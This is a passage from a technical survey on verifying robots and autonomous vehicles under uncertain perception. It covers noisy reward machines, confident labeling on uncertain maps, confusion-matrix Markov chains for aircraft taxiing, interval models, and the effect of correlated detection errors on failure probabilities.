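Sometimes a learned machine works better than the intended one. When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM outperformed the correct handwritten machine. The handwritten machine moves straight to success if coffee and the office appear together, so false detections of both gradually build up a belief in success that ends episodes too early. The learned machine slows this buildup. Because it partly corrects for these particular sensors, it is a less reliable description of the robot's intended task.

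For a guarantee, errors in the machine add a term to the simple bound on differing traces. Let φ be the intended task and φ′ the learned one. Then

|P(φ holds on the true trace) − P(φ′ holds on the reported trace)| ≤ P(φ and φ′ disagree on the true trace) + P(the two traces differ).

Installing better sensors after training reduces only the second term. Parac and colleagues bound neither term, and the one proposition they prove about Prob-IRM concerns the reward formula. Testing the finished robot is still possible because the supervisor knows the true outcomes.

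Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) prove a result about learned machines in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, but without noisy detectors. They infer both the labeling function and the machine from an expert's behavior, assuming they know exactly how the expert acts after every history. If there are S environment states and at most U machine states, histories of up to S × U² steps are enough to rule out every machine that longer histories could rule out. For the office grid with four machine states, that is 1,728 steps. But different machines can lead to the same behavior, so the result does not identify which one the expert used.

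### Generating the machine from a task description

In RM-VLM, the method of Parac, Ardon and colleagues, a language model writes the propositions and the reward machine from a description of the task, instead of learning the machine from noisy traces. A vision-language model then labels camera images. Their experiments use Gemma-4-31B for both steps. Sensor errors can no longer corrupt the machine, but the language model may write a machine that doesn't match the task.

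The generated machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 cases, with ten attempts at each of 12 tasks. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions applied at once, but software can detect such errors automatically. Asking for one machine per subtask was important, because the model failed every attempt at three of the four robot-arm tasks when it had to write a single machine for the whole task. The policy experiments used propositions and machines written by experts, so they did not test the complete process.

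Like Prob-IRM, RM-VLM takes account of how often the labeler errs on each proposition. From the measured true and false positive rates it calculates P(L̃ | L), the probability that the labeler reports L̃ when the truth is L. Prob-IRM has a fixed prior for each proposition separately, whereas RM-VLM uses a joint prior P(L | u), the probability that the true label is L when the machine is in state u. This prior excludes physically impossible combinations. The new belief in state u′ is proportional to

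Σ b(u) × P(L | u) × P(L̃ | L), summed over all pairs (u, L) with δ(u, L) = u′.

In the paper's example, a robot must reach a red object on a grid of 64 cells, six of which contain a red, green or blue circle or triangle. The labeler detects each proposition with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. If it reports "red" but no shape, applying Bayes' rule to the red detector alone, as in Prob-IRM, gives a 37% chance that the robot has arrived. But every red object also has a shape, so either "red" is a false alarm or the labeler missed the shape. A false alarm on one of the 58 empty cells is much more likely, and RM-VLM's belief that the robot has arrived is 6%. If the labeler reports "red" and "circle" together, the belief rises to 84%.

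Physical constraints can also add states to the machine. A locked drawer cannot open, so the machine for opening it requires "unlocked" before "open", and a false report of "open" alone cannot complete the task.

### How well the corrected belief works

Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained policies from recorded data on the colored grid, a simulated robot arm and a 3D room with objects to collect. On all 12 tasks, RM-VLM beat every baseline without a reward machine, including two in which the vision-language model judged the whole task at once. On the grid and in the 3D room, the labels were so accurate that trusting them worked as well as the belief update. The robot arm, which handles a cube, a lockable drawer and a lockable window, was a better test of the update. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

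| Robot-arm task | Trusting the labels | Independent updating | RM-VLM belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The two simpler methods used machines without the extra "unlocked" states, so the improvement comes from the machine and the belief update together.

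The vision-language model averaged 86% accuracy on these images, but only 59% for "the window is fully open". Always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time, since the window is fully open in 36% of frames. The task where RM-VLM fell far short of true labels was closing and locking both the drawer and the window, which is also the only task that requires recognizing when they are closed. A different learning algorithm trained on the same labels reached a 92% success rate on this task, so the success rate does not directly measure the labeler's quality.

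Parac, Ardon and colleagues also added artificial errors to the grid's true labels. In a task that required visiting all six objects in a prescribed color order, they flipped each entry with a fixed probability. With 0.5% of entries flipped, a robot that trusted the labels got the machine's state wrong in 15% of episodes. The simple bound is useless at this error rate because it exceeds 100% for five propositions and 47 steps, the average length of the recorded episodes. With 2% of entries flipped, RM-VLM succeeded in 79% of episodes, compared with 55% for trusting the labels and none for independent updating.

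The belief update needs the labeler's error rates, which Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured on trajectories with known true labels. At a 5% label-flip rate, RM-VLM succeeded in 52% of episodes with the correct rate and 54% with half that rate. With twice the correct rate, the belief became too spread out to learn from and success fell to zero, so overestimating the labeler's errors as a precaution is not always safe.

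Like Prob-IRM, RM-VLM has been tested experimentally but has no probabilistic guarantee. Its formal result shows only that the reward formula reduces to the ordinary one when the machine's state is certain. Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested each trained policy on 200 new episodes. Those tests can support an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for that policy in the same simulator.

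## Planning a robot's route on a map with uncertain labels

A limit on the failure rate is easier to prove in advance when all labeling errors have a single cause that stays the same throughout the run. This is the case for a robot that knows its own position but has only a rough map of the objects around it. If the map shows a table half a metre too far left, the labels about that table contain the same half-metre error at every step.

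In *Optimal Temporal Logic Planning in Probabilistic Semantic Maps*, Fu, Atanasov and colleagues (2015) plan routes for such a robot. The robot builds its map from sensor readings while estimating its own position on it, a method called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). The map gives a Gaussian distribution over the positions of landmarks such as tables and doors. Fu and colleagues assume that the robot knows each landmark's type and moves exactly as commanded.

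Fu and colleagues use a labeling function L(x, m) that takes the robot's state x and a map m, and returns the propositions that hold, such as "within 1 metre of landmark 3". The robot doesn't have the true map, so it cannot be sure which state the task's automaton is in. This makes the exact planning problem partially observable, as in the gold mine example. Fu and colleagues simplify the problem by discarding every uncertain label.

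### Labels the robot is confident of

The planner picks a probability δ, such as 95%, and a set of maps that contains the true one with probability δ, called the confidence region. The δ-confident labeling function is

L^δ(x) = L(x, m̄) if L(x, m) = L(x, m̄) for every map m in the region, and the empty label otherwise.

Here m̄ is the map with every landmark at its average position. An empty label leaves the automaton in its current state.

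Suppose the robot must come within 1 metre of a landmark, and the error in the landmark's position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each direction. The 95% region is then a circle with a radius of 0.73 metres. A robot at its center is within 1 metre of every point in the circle, so it keeps the label. With a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, the radius is 1.47 metres. No position is within 1 metre of every point in that circle, so the robot cannot be confident anywhere that it has arrived. Lowering δ from 95% to 50% shrinks the radius to 0.71 metres, and a robot at the center keeps the label again.

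If the true map is in the region, every event in the confident trace happened, but the trace may omit other events that happened. If the task is only to reach certain places, an omission at worst makes the robot travel farther than necessary.

The method can be very cautious. If the maps differ on one proposition, the robot discards the whole label, including the propositions on which the maps agree. The method also evaluates each step separately. A robot sweeping back and forth across the 1.47-metre circle would come within 1 metre of any landmark inside it, but the maps differ on when this happens, so every label is empty and the planner does not count the visit.

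### Which formulas the guarantee covers

Fu and colleagues prove that if the automaton accepts the confident trace of a route, the route satisfies the task on the true map with probability δ. (The theorem says "equal to δ", but the argument shows "at least δ", because the route may also succeed on maps outside the region.)

With probability δ, the true map is in the region. If it is, every label the robot kept is correct, and the true trace differs from the confident one only where the robot discarded a label. To ensure that filling in the true labels there cannot turn an accepted trace into a rejected one, the proof restricts the formula so that whenever the automaton accepts a trace, it also accepts that trace with extra labels inserted anywhere.

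Formulas for reaching places, in any order or in a fixed one, have this property. For example, if a trace satisfies "eventually (gold and eventually depot)", it still does after extra labels are added. The formula "(not depot) until gold", which forbids visiting the depot before finding gold, does not have the property. If the robot may have passed through the depot on its way to the gold, the confident trace has a gap there and then "gold", so the automaton accepts it even though the robot may have broken the rule on the true map. Formulas with "next" also lack the property, because an inserted label can separate two events that must be adjacent.

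"Always" formulas also lack the property, so Fu and colleagues treat doubt about safety as a violation. The planner accepts a route only if it is safe at every step on every map in the region. Reaching the goals and staying safe are both guaranteed when the true map is in the region, so the robot does both with probability at least δ.

For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't weaken as the route gets longer. The printed proof considers one step at a time, which alone would not be enough, but all the kept labels are correct together whenever the true map is in the region. This requires a region that covers all landmarks jointly. In one example, Fu and colleagues draw a separate 95% ellipse around each of two landmarks and conclude that the robot avoids both with probability 95%. If the two position errors are independent, the probability that both landmarks are inside their ellipses is only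 90.25%. With ten landmarks it falls to 60%, or to 50% in the worst case, when the failure probabilities add up (the union bound). Using 99.5% ellipses, which are only a third wider, restores 95% for ten landmarks.

The guarantee also concerns one fixed map. If the true map is outside the region, it is outside on every run, so a robot that repeats its route a hundred times in the same building could fail every time. If the SLAM system's 95% regions contain the true map only 80% of the time, the guarantee is 80%.

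### The cost of confidence in a simulation

Once the confident labels are fixed, planning becomes a shortest-path search over pairs of robot state and automaton state. Fu and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated map of squares, circles, triangles, diamonds and hexagons. The robot had to visit a triangle, then a place near both a diamond and a circle, then a place near both a circle and a square. It also had to visit a hexagon at some point and never be within 2 metres of two squares at once.

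From the same starting point, the shortest route was 38 metres at δ = 95% and 34 metres at δ = 50%. The difference was mainly due to a triangle whose position was very uncertain. The planner routed the robot to this triangle at 50%, but to another with a better-known position at 95%.

The planner's original objective is the length of the route plus a penalty of κ metres multiplied by the probability of failure. Using the guaranteed probabilities, the total is 38 + 0.05κ for the longer route and 34 + 0.5κ for the shorter one. The longer route has the lower total whenever κ exceeds 9. When κ is below 40, staying put and accepting the full penalty is better than either route. The longer route is therefore the better choice whenever the robot should move at all. Fu and colleagues report only the planned routes, not how often the robot would succeed on maps drawn from the distribution.

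### Propositions about beliefs

A robot may also be unsure of its own position. An underwater vehicle, for example, drifts with the current and gets accurate GPS readings only at the surface. For such robots, Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian (2022), in *Planning with SiMBA*, define propositions on the belief over the robot's position instead of on the position itself. The proposition "in A" holds at step k if

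P(x_k is in A) > 1 − α,

where α is a small number chosen by the user. In their model the planner can predict these beliefs before the run, so it knows which propositions will hold and which state the automaton will be in.

Negation then has a weak meaning. With α = 1%, "not (in A)" means only that the probability of being in A is at most 99%, so if A is a hazard, a robot with a 98% chance of being in A still satisfies "not (in A)". Ho and colleagues therefore add a separate proposition, which holds if the robot is outside A with probability at least 1 − α.

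Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, use similar propositions for landmarks whose position and class are both uncertain. "Near a landmark of class c" holds if

the largest value, over all landmarks i, of P(the robot is within r of landmark i) × P(landmark i has class c) is at least 1 − α.

Each proposition has its own α, so a user can demand more certainty about avoiding a hostile patrol than about reaching a destination. Their planner also predicts how much the robot will learn about a landmark's position by looking at it, so it can find routes that are impossible on the initial map. Fu and colleagues' planner never updates the initial map.

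In one example, a drone must not be near a pole until it reaches a person. "Not near a pole" is a plain negation, so α = 5% would allow a 94% chance of being too close. To forbid a 1% chance, the user has to set α to 99%. Taking the largest probability over all landmarks never overstates the chance of reaching a goal, such as being near at least one person, but it can understate the risk from hazards. If the drone has an independent 0.9% chance of being too close to each of ten poles, the largest probability is 0.9%, but the chance of being too close to at least one pole is 8.6%.

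### From every step to the whole run

A formula over beliefs limits the risk at each step, but a passenger cares about the risk over the whole run. Suppose a plan satisfies "always at least 99% sure of being safe" for 100 steps. The union bound limits the total risk only to 100 × 1% = 100%, which gives no guarantee. If the risks at different steps are independent, the whole run is safe with probability at least 0.99^100, or about 37%. If all the risk comes from one shared cause that would make every step unsafe, that probability is still at least 99%.

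The worst case can happen. A corridor has 100 cells, and exactly one of them, equally likely to be any of the 100, contains a hidden pit. Each cell has a 99% chance of being safe, but a robot that drives the whole length is certain to fall into the pit.

How much probability is lost depends on how many steps the formula relies on.

| Requirement on the belief | What it guarantees about the world |
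|---|---|
| eventually 99% sure of being at the depot | the robot reaches the depot with probability at least 99% |
| 95% sure of each of three places, visited in order | the robot visits all three in order with probability at least 85% |
| always 99% sure of being safe, for 100 steps | nothing, or about 37% if the risks are independent |
| always 99.99% sure of being safe, for 100 steps | the whole run is safe with probability at least 99% |

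If the robot updates its belief during the run, the formula rules out this plan. Once the robot has crossed the first cell safely, the pit must be in one of the other 99, so the risk at the next cell is slightly over 1%. More generally, if every step has at least a 99% chance of being safe given that all earlier steps were safe, the whole run is safe with probability at least about 37%. This bound doesn't require independence, because the probability that the whole run is safe is the product of these conditional probabilities. The beliefs that Ho and colleagues use for planning do not take earlier safety into account, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

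A joint probability over the whole map avoids the loss if the map is the only unknown and does not change. In the corridor, any 95% region includes at least 95 of the possible pit positions. The route crosses all of them, so Fu and colleagues' method would reject the route at the first one.

The method doesn't work for drift that changes at every step or for moving pedestrians, because no single map then determines all the labels. The planner would need a region for the whole sequence of errors, which the conformal bound on the largest error in a drive provides. Updating the map also weakens the guarantee. If the robot replans ten times, each time with a new 99% region, the union bound guarantees only 90% for the mission.

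### Checking labels along the way

In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) object that planners with a probability threshold ignore every label below it and treat all labels above it as equally certain. Their own planner uses every label's probability in each cell of a grid. At each step, the robot senses the labels of its own and neighboring cells, replaces their probabilities with 0 or 1, and replans if anything has changed.

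The planner assigns a penalty β to each step and discounts later penalties by a factor γ per step. Breaking the task rule adds a penalty of β/(1 − γ), which is also the total penalty for continuing forever without finishing the task. A plan's expected total penalty is therefore below β/(1 − γ) exactly when the plan has some chance of success.

Taheri and Aksaray prove that the robot always completes the task if its sensing is exact and, at every point in the mission, some plan still has a chance of success. The robot then sees any violation one cell ahead and avoids it. Until it finishes, it keeps discovering the labels of unknown cells, which it can do only a limited number of times because the grid is finite.

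In simulation, a robot had to find a pick-up point and then a delivery point on 500 random maps of 6 by 6 cells. The proposed method succeeded on all 500, with an average route length of 9.75. An earlier method that plans only once succeeded on 139, because it can wait forever for a label in a cell that doesn't have it. With replanning added, the earlier method also succeeded on all 500, with an average length of 10.67, so replanning explains the difference in success. The simulation gave the robot exact labels and placed at least one pick-up and one delivery point on every map. In tests with a real drone, the labels were AprilTags, printed markers designed for cameras to recognize easily.

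Taheri and Aksaray consider exact sensing a mild assumption because modern sensors are accurate, but their theorem doesn't cover incorrect readings. If a mission depends on the labels of 20 cells and each reading is wrong with probability 1%, the guaranteed success rate falls from 100% to 80%. A missed hazard can end the mission at once. Missing the only delivery point can leave the robot with no plan that could succeed given the labels it has read, which violates the second assumption.

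### Labels in a compressed state space

Labels can be uncertain even when the sensors are perfect. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) verifies systems whose state has too many dimensions to check directly, such as a robot described by its position and 24 laser range readings. A neural network called an encoder compresses the robot's 26 numbers to two, and the verification takes place in this smaller "latent" space. The regions that define the labels, such as obstacles, are in the original space, and one latent cell can contain states from both inside and outside an obstacle.

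Reed and colleagues transfer a region by encoding random points from it, drawing the smallest convex shape around the results, and enlarging the shape by a margin. The enlarged shape contains every encoded point of the region except with a small probability η. A latent cell gets the label "outside the obstacle" only if it lies entirely outside the obstacle's shape. It gets "inside" only if it avoids the shapes for everything outside the obstacle. Cells near the boundary get neither. As with δ-confident labels, the labeling may omit true statements but should not include false ones.

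For a given state x, their lemma puts the confidence that its latent cell has no false label at

(1 − η)^(|AP| − |L(x)|) or more,

where |AP| counts all the propositions and their negations, and |L(x)| counts those that are true at x. The exponent is the number of false statements that the cell could wrongly receive, which equals the number of regions. For ten regions and η = 5%, the product is 60%.

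The proof derives this product from the union bound, but the union bound gives only 1 − 10 × 5% = 50%. The product requires a further assumption, such as independence between the errors in different shapes. Drawing a separate, independent sample for each region after training the encoder would justify the product, but reusing the same points for several regions might not. The distinction hardly matters in the experiments, where η is at most one in 100,000 and the two bounds for ten regions differ by less than one part in 100 million.

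A more important limitation is that the lemma covers a single state, while a run passes through many. For the labels to be right throughout the run, every shape has to be right, including those for the areas outside each region. A rectangle in a plane needs one shape for its inside and four convex shapes for its outside, so ten rectangles need 50. With η = 1/100,000, the union bound gives a probability of at least 99.95% that all 50 are right. The number of steps doesn't affect this bound, because the shapes stay fixed after sampling. For their main result, on reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, Reed and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability among the shapes of each type, which doesn't require independence.

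This confidence covers only the labels. The bounds on how the robot moves through the latent space depend on separate assumptions about the smoothness of its dynamics. Using the labels and these bounds together, Reed and colleagues verified that the laser-guided robot reaches its goal without a collision from about 48% of the latent space.

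## Aircraft taxiing: from a confusion matrix to the probability of leaving the taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways by camera. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates where the aircraft is and which way it points, and a controller steers by these estimates. A wrong estimate turns the aircraft, so the next image shows the taxiway from a different position. Most errors do no harm, because the controller can correct a small wrong turn at the next step. A useful calculation of the probability of leaving the taxiway therefore has to include what the aircraft does after each error.

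The calculation starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network reports each class for each true class on a test set.

### Turning a confusion matrix into a Markov chain

Badithela and colleagues describe the construction for their car and pedestrian. Let C(y, x) be the share of test images of true class x that the classifier reports as y. The controller always reacts to a report in the same way, so in a given state each report leads to exactly one next state. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is then

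P(s, s′) = Σ C(y, x), summed over all reports y that make the controller move the car from s to s′.

In one state of Badithela and colleagues' car example, the car is moving at speed 5 and a pedestrian is on the sidewalk. At the car's position, the controller brakes if the classifier reports a pedestrian or an object and accelerates if it reports an empty sidewalk. The classifier reports a pedestrian or an object with probability 12/15, so the car slows to 4 with that probability and speeds up to 6 with probability 3/15. Repeating this for every position and speed gives a Markov chain that contains the classifier's error rates but no images or neural network. A program called a model checker (they use Storm) then computes the probability that the chain satisfies a temporal formula.

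They prove that the probability computed on the chain equals the probability that the system satisfies the formula. The proof is short because they define the system so that each report is drawn from the confusion matrix, independently at every step. The theorem therefore confirms that the construction is correct, but not that a real classifier makes errors this way.

The model also explains why raising recall, the share of real pedestrians that the classifier reports, led to more unnecessary stops in their simulations. Higher recall usually comes with more false alarms, and therefore lower precision. In the experiment's matrices, a classifier with recall r and precision p reports another object as a pedestrian with probability r × (1/p − 1) / 2. This is 5% when both are 90%, and 20% if raising recall to 95% lowers precision to 70%. A car with a top speed of 1 can stop in a single step, so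 one such report at the wrong moment makes it stop unnecessarily.

### The taxiing model

TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline and its heading error, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the taxiway's. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide both quantities into classes and compute the confusion matrices on 11,108 images. The aircraft's true class changes as it moves, so the chain uses the matrix row for the current true class.

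A simplified heading matrix with invented counts shows how this works.

| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (1,000 images) | 30 | 960 | 10 |
| Right (500 images) | 5 | 45 | 450 |

Suppose the controller corrects the heading error reported by TaxiNet by turning the aircraft one heading class in the opposite direction. An aircraft that points straight stays straight with probability 96%. With probability 3%, TaxiNet classifies its heading as "left" and the controller turns it to the right. From there, the probability is 90% that it returns to straight, 9% that it keeps its heading, and 1% that it turns even further right. If that last turn counts as a failure, the aircraft fails in this way within two steps with probability 3% × 1% = 0.03%. The full model also tracks the sideways distance, which changes with the heading.

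Păsăreanu and colleagues check two safety properties. The aircraft must never leave the taxiway, and its heading error must never exceed a fixed limit. For each property, the model checker computes the probability of a violation within N steps.

They also add a run-time check, based on an analysis of the network, that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82%) pass. If an image fails the check, the system takes a new one, up to ten times. The confusion matrix for the version with the check covers only images that pass.

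The study plots the failure probabilities as curves without printing their values. Recalculating them by hand from the model code in its appendix gives approximately the values below. The second row extends the same model to a longer horizon.

| Steps | Leaves taxiway, no check | Leaves taxiway, with check | Turns too far, no check | Turns too far, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
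| 30 | 21% | 14% | 25% | 13% |

The check roughly halves both risks over four steps. Over 30 steps, it still halves the risk of turning too far but lowers the risk of leaving the taxiway by only a third. The four-step figures also don't reliably predict the risks of a longer taxi. If every step carried the same risk, 0.9% over four steps would grow to about 7% over 30, but the 30-step figure is 21%. The early steps are probably safer because an aircraft needs several bad readings to move from the centerline to the edge.

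The benefit of the check depends on the new images being different from the rejected one. An image fails with probability 17.9%. The model treats each new image as an independent draw, so the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. But images taken from the same spot a moment apart are nearly identical. A patch of glare or worn paint could easily make the first image fail and still be in view for the next nine. If the cause of failure always stays in view, all ten images fail together, and the aircraft has no accepted reading in 17.9% of cases.

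### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Each probability in the chain is estimated from a limited number of images. In the invented matrix, TaxiNet misreads 5 of 500 right-pointing images as "left", which gives an estimate of 1% with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 2.3%. A chain that uses 1% could therefore understate this error rate by more than half.

Păsăreanu and colleagues account for this uncertainty with a tool called FACT, which uses the counts behind each probability to compute a confidence interval for the failure probability, in their case over four steps. More test images make the interval narrower. The calculation assumes that the test images are independent samples and that the aircraft will encounter images from the same distribution, so the interval doesn't account for new conditions such as a wet taxiway.

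An error rate can also vary within a class. A detector that finds an obstacle in 90% of images taken between 20 and 25 metres away might find it in 93% at 20 metres and only 87% at 25. If a car spends most of its time near 25 metres, the 90% estimate is too optimistic, even if it comes from unlimited data. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems for a car that must brake automatically for a stationary obstacle. The detector reports only whether it detects the obstacle, and the car brakes only while the obstacle is detected.

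Their method first divides the possible states into bins, here bands of distance. For each bin it computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability, a standard interval whose coverage is at least the stated level for every true probability. The method divides the permitted error α equally among the |S| bins, so each interval fails with probability at most α/|S|. By the union bound, the intervals all contain their true detection probabilities with probability at least 1 − α.

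Suppose there are 40 bands, α is 5%, and the detector finds the obstacle in 90 of 100 images in one band. An ordinary 95% interval for that band runs from 82% to 95%. Each band's share of α is 0.125%, which widens the interval to about 77% to 97%.

The last step allows for variation within the bin. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression to all the data, giving a smooth curve that predicts the detection probability at each distance. If the curve changes by 6 percentage points within a bin, they extend the interval by 6 points at both ends, which here gives 71% to 100%.

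The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of a safe run over all choices within the ranges. The theorem then is:

With probability at least 1 − α over the test data, the true probability of a safe run lies between these two values.

The theorem as printed omits "with probability at least 1 − α", but the proof establishes the result only at that confidence level. The theorem requires a conservative model of the car's motion, one that includes every move the real car could make. It also requires the fitted curve to change at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. This second condition is hard to check on a real detector because the true probability at each exact distance is unknown.

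### How well the intervals cover the true risk

Cleaveland and colleagues first tested the method with an artificial detector whose true probabilities they knew. Its detection probability was 50% at 35 metres and increased as the car got closer. For a car starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the full method's interval contained the true probability of a safe run at every bin width. Without the last widening step, the interval contained it only when the bins were very narrow. In this experiment, 70% of the calculated widening was also enough.

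Wider bins contain more images, which narrows the confidence intervals, but the detection probability varies more within each bin. In the experiment, wide bins gave safe but very loose bounds.

The second test ran YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. To build the model, Cleaveland and colleagues drove a simulated car towards a parked Toyota Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, starting about 210 metres away, and collected 181,000 detection results. They then did another 500 runs with the braking system in control, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the collision probability.

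The full method's interval contained that whole range at every bin width. The simpler models did worse:

- Single estimates without confidence intervals never contained the true value. This is the approach of a later paper by Badithela and colleagues, which uses a separate confusion matrix for each distance band.
- Confidence intervals without the extra widening worked only for small bins.
- Intervals taken directly from the fitted curve failed for small bins, although they had worked almost perfectly with the artificial detector, whose true probabilities followed exactly that type of curve.

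The last result is a reason for caution about the theorem's second condition, because the full method uses the same type of curve, though only to estimate how much the detection probability changes within a bin. That estimate was good enough in this simulation, but if a detector fails suddenly at one distance, for instance because of a reflection, its detection probability could change far more within a bin than a smooth curve does.

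### When the same error repeats

All of these models draw a new error at every step from a distribution that depends only on the current state. This assumption is often wrong for a camera approaching a parked car. A detector that misses the car because of its unusual color will probably miss it again in the next frame.

Suppose two detectors have the same confusion matrix, each missing obstacles in 10% of frames, and a collision requires a detector to miss an obstacle in five consecutive frames. If the first detector's misses are independent, it misses an obstacle in all five frames with probability 0.1^5, or 0.00001. If the second always misses one obstacle in ten and always finds the others, the probability is 0.1, which is 10,000 times higher.

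| How the 10% of misses occur | All five frames missed | At least one of five missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 0.001% | 41% |
| In runs that last five frames on average | 4.1% | 18% |
| In 91% of frames on one drive in ten, and 1% on the others | 6.2% | 14% |
| Always for the same one obstacle in ten | 10% | 10% |

The two columns change in opposite directions. Assuming independence understates the risk when an accident requires several errors in a row, but overstates it when a single error is enough. A single error is enough in the pedestrian example of Badithela and colleagues, because the car needs ten acceptable reports in a row. If the classifier gave the same report at all ten steps, the car would stop correctly whenever that report was "pedestrian", which is 67% of the time, compared with 9% when errors are independent.

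Taxiing is closer to the first kind. In the simplified heading matrix, two consecutive false reports of "left" cause a failure with probability 0.03%. If a tire mark on the taxiway causes the first false report and is still in view at the next step, that probability could be close to 3%. The failure probabilities calculated for TaxiNet could therefore be much too low, and no one could tell from the confusion matrix.

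Intervals give limited protection against repeated errors. The model checker can use a different value from each interval at every step when it searches for the worst case. Its bound therefore also covers dependent errors, as long as the probability of a miss, given everything earlier in the run, stays within the interval. In the example with 90 detections in 100 images, the interval for the miss probability before the last widening is 3% to 23%. If that interval held at each of five consecutive frames, the probability of missing all five would be at most 0.23^5, or 0.06%. But if the detector always misses the same obstacles, the probability of a second miss after the first is 100%, far outside the interval.

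Repeated errors can also make the intervals too narrow, because a Clopper–Pearson interval treats every image as an independent trial. Cleaveland and colleagues' 181,000 results come from only 500 drives, so a band 5 metres wide contains about 4,300 results, eight or nine from each drive. If each drive's results within a band were all the same, the band would contain only 500 independent results, and its confidence interval should be almost three times as wide. Counting each drive once per band would avoid this.

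*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) also uses an interval model that draws a new random environment at each step.

### Tracking runs of errors

Many driving systems pass detections to a tracker, which keeps an object on record for a while after the detector stops detecting it. This protects well against isolated errors but much less against persistent ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At a 10% miss rate, the probability of 14 consecutive misses is 1 in 100 trillion if errors are independent, but about 0.5% if runs of misses last five frames on average.

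*The missing link* (2021) makes this step an explicit part of the safety argument. An engineer has to supply a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors using the probabilities of errors in single frames. One such formula multiplies the single-frame probabilities, but it is valid only when the errors are independent. The formula can also vary with the conditions. One that holds in dry weather may not hold in rain, for example, because rain can disturb many frames in a row.

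Adding memory to the model can give a better formula. The state of the Markov chain then includes the last report as well as the car's position and speed, and the detector has two miss probabilities, one after a detection and one after a miss. For an overall miss rate of 10% and an average run of five misses, these probabilities are 2.2% and 80%. The probability of missing five frames in a row is then 0.1 × 0.8^4, or 4.1%. A model checker can handle the larger chain as before.

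The two probabilities have to be estimated from recorded sequences, because shuffling the test images would break up the runs of misses without changing the confusion matrix. Even this model may be too simple, since it assumes that a run of misses is as likely to continue after twenty frames as after one. An obstacle that the detector can never recognize doesn't fit this assumption.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes perception errors by two numbers, how often the detector sees an object and how long its gaps in detection last. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, success depended much more on the length of the gaps than on the detection rate. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. A detector with a better confusion matrix can therefore be more dangerous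 if its misses, though fewer, come in longer runs.

A second way is to group the data by the conditions that cause errors to repeat. For example, the third row of the table could describe a case where one drive in ten takes place in fog. A pooled confusion matrix shows a 10% miss rate and implies a 0.001% chance of missing five frames. Separate matrices for fog and clear weather give the correct 6.2%, even though errors within each drive are still independent.

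In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to TaxiNet, which estimates headings much less accurately in the dark. They divide a journey into scenarios, each with one environment condition, a fixed number of steps and its own confusion matrix. The distribution over the aircraft's states at the end of one scenario is the starting distribution for the next. For a known sequence of scenarios, they can calculate the failure probability exactly within the model. They also give rules for calculating an upper bound on it when the order and number of scenarios are not known in advance.

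Grouping works only for conditions that an expert has identified and collected data for. Within a scenario, the analysis still draws a new error at every step, so separate matrices for bright and dark images would not account for a tire mark that TaxiNet misreads in any light.

The miss rate gives a bound even if nothing is known about how errors depend on one another. A detector can't miss all five frames without missing the first, so if it misses 10% of obstacles in that frame, the probability of missing all five is at most 10%. The miss rate alone can't give a smaller bound, because a detector that misses the same 10% of obstacles in every frame reaches this one. Testing complete runs can give a tighter limit. The 62% to 70% interval from Cleaveland and colleagues' braking runs holds however the frames within a run depend on one another, because each run counts as a single trial. But those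 500 runs cover only one controller, one starting distance and one speed, whereas engineers can reuse a confusion matrix when they change the controller.

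## Conformal error bounds in verification and control: the mountain car and the shielded agent

A complete run can also serve as a single data point for bounding the size of errors. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses whole runs to bound the error of a car's camera, then computes every state the car could reach if the camera's errors stay within that bound. Later that year, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extended the method and tried it on a second vehicle.

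The first vehicle is Mountain Car, a standard simulated test problem in reinforcement learning. The car starts in a valley and must reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it first has to back up the left hill to gain momentum. If p is its position, v its velocity and u the thrust (between −1 and 1), each step changes them to

p′ = p + v and v′ = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p).

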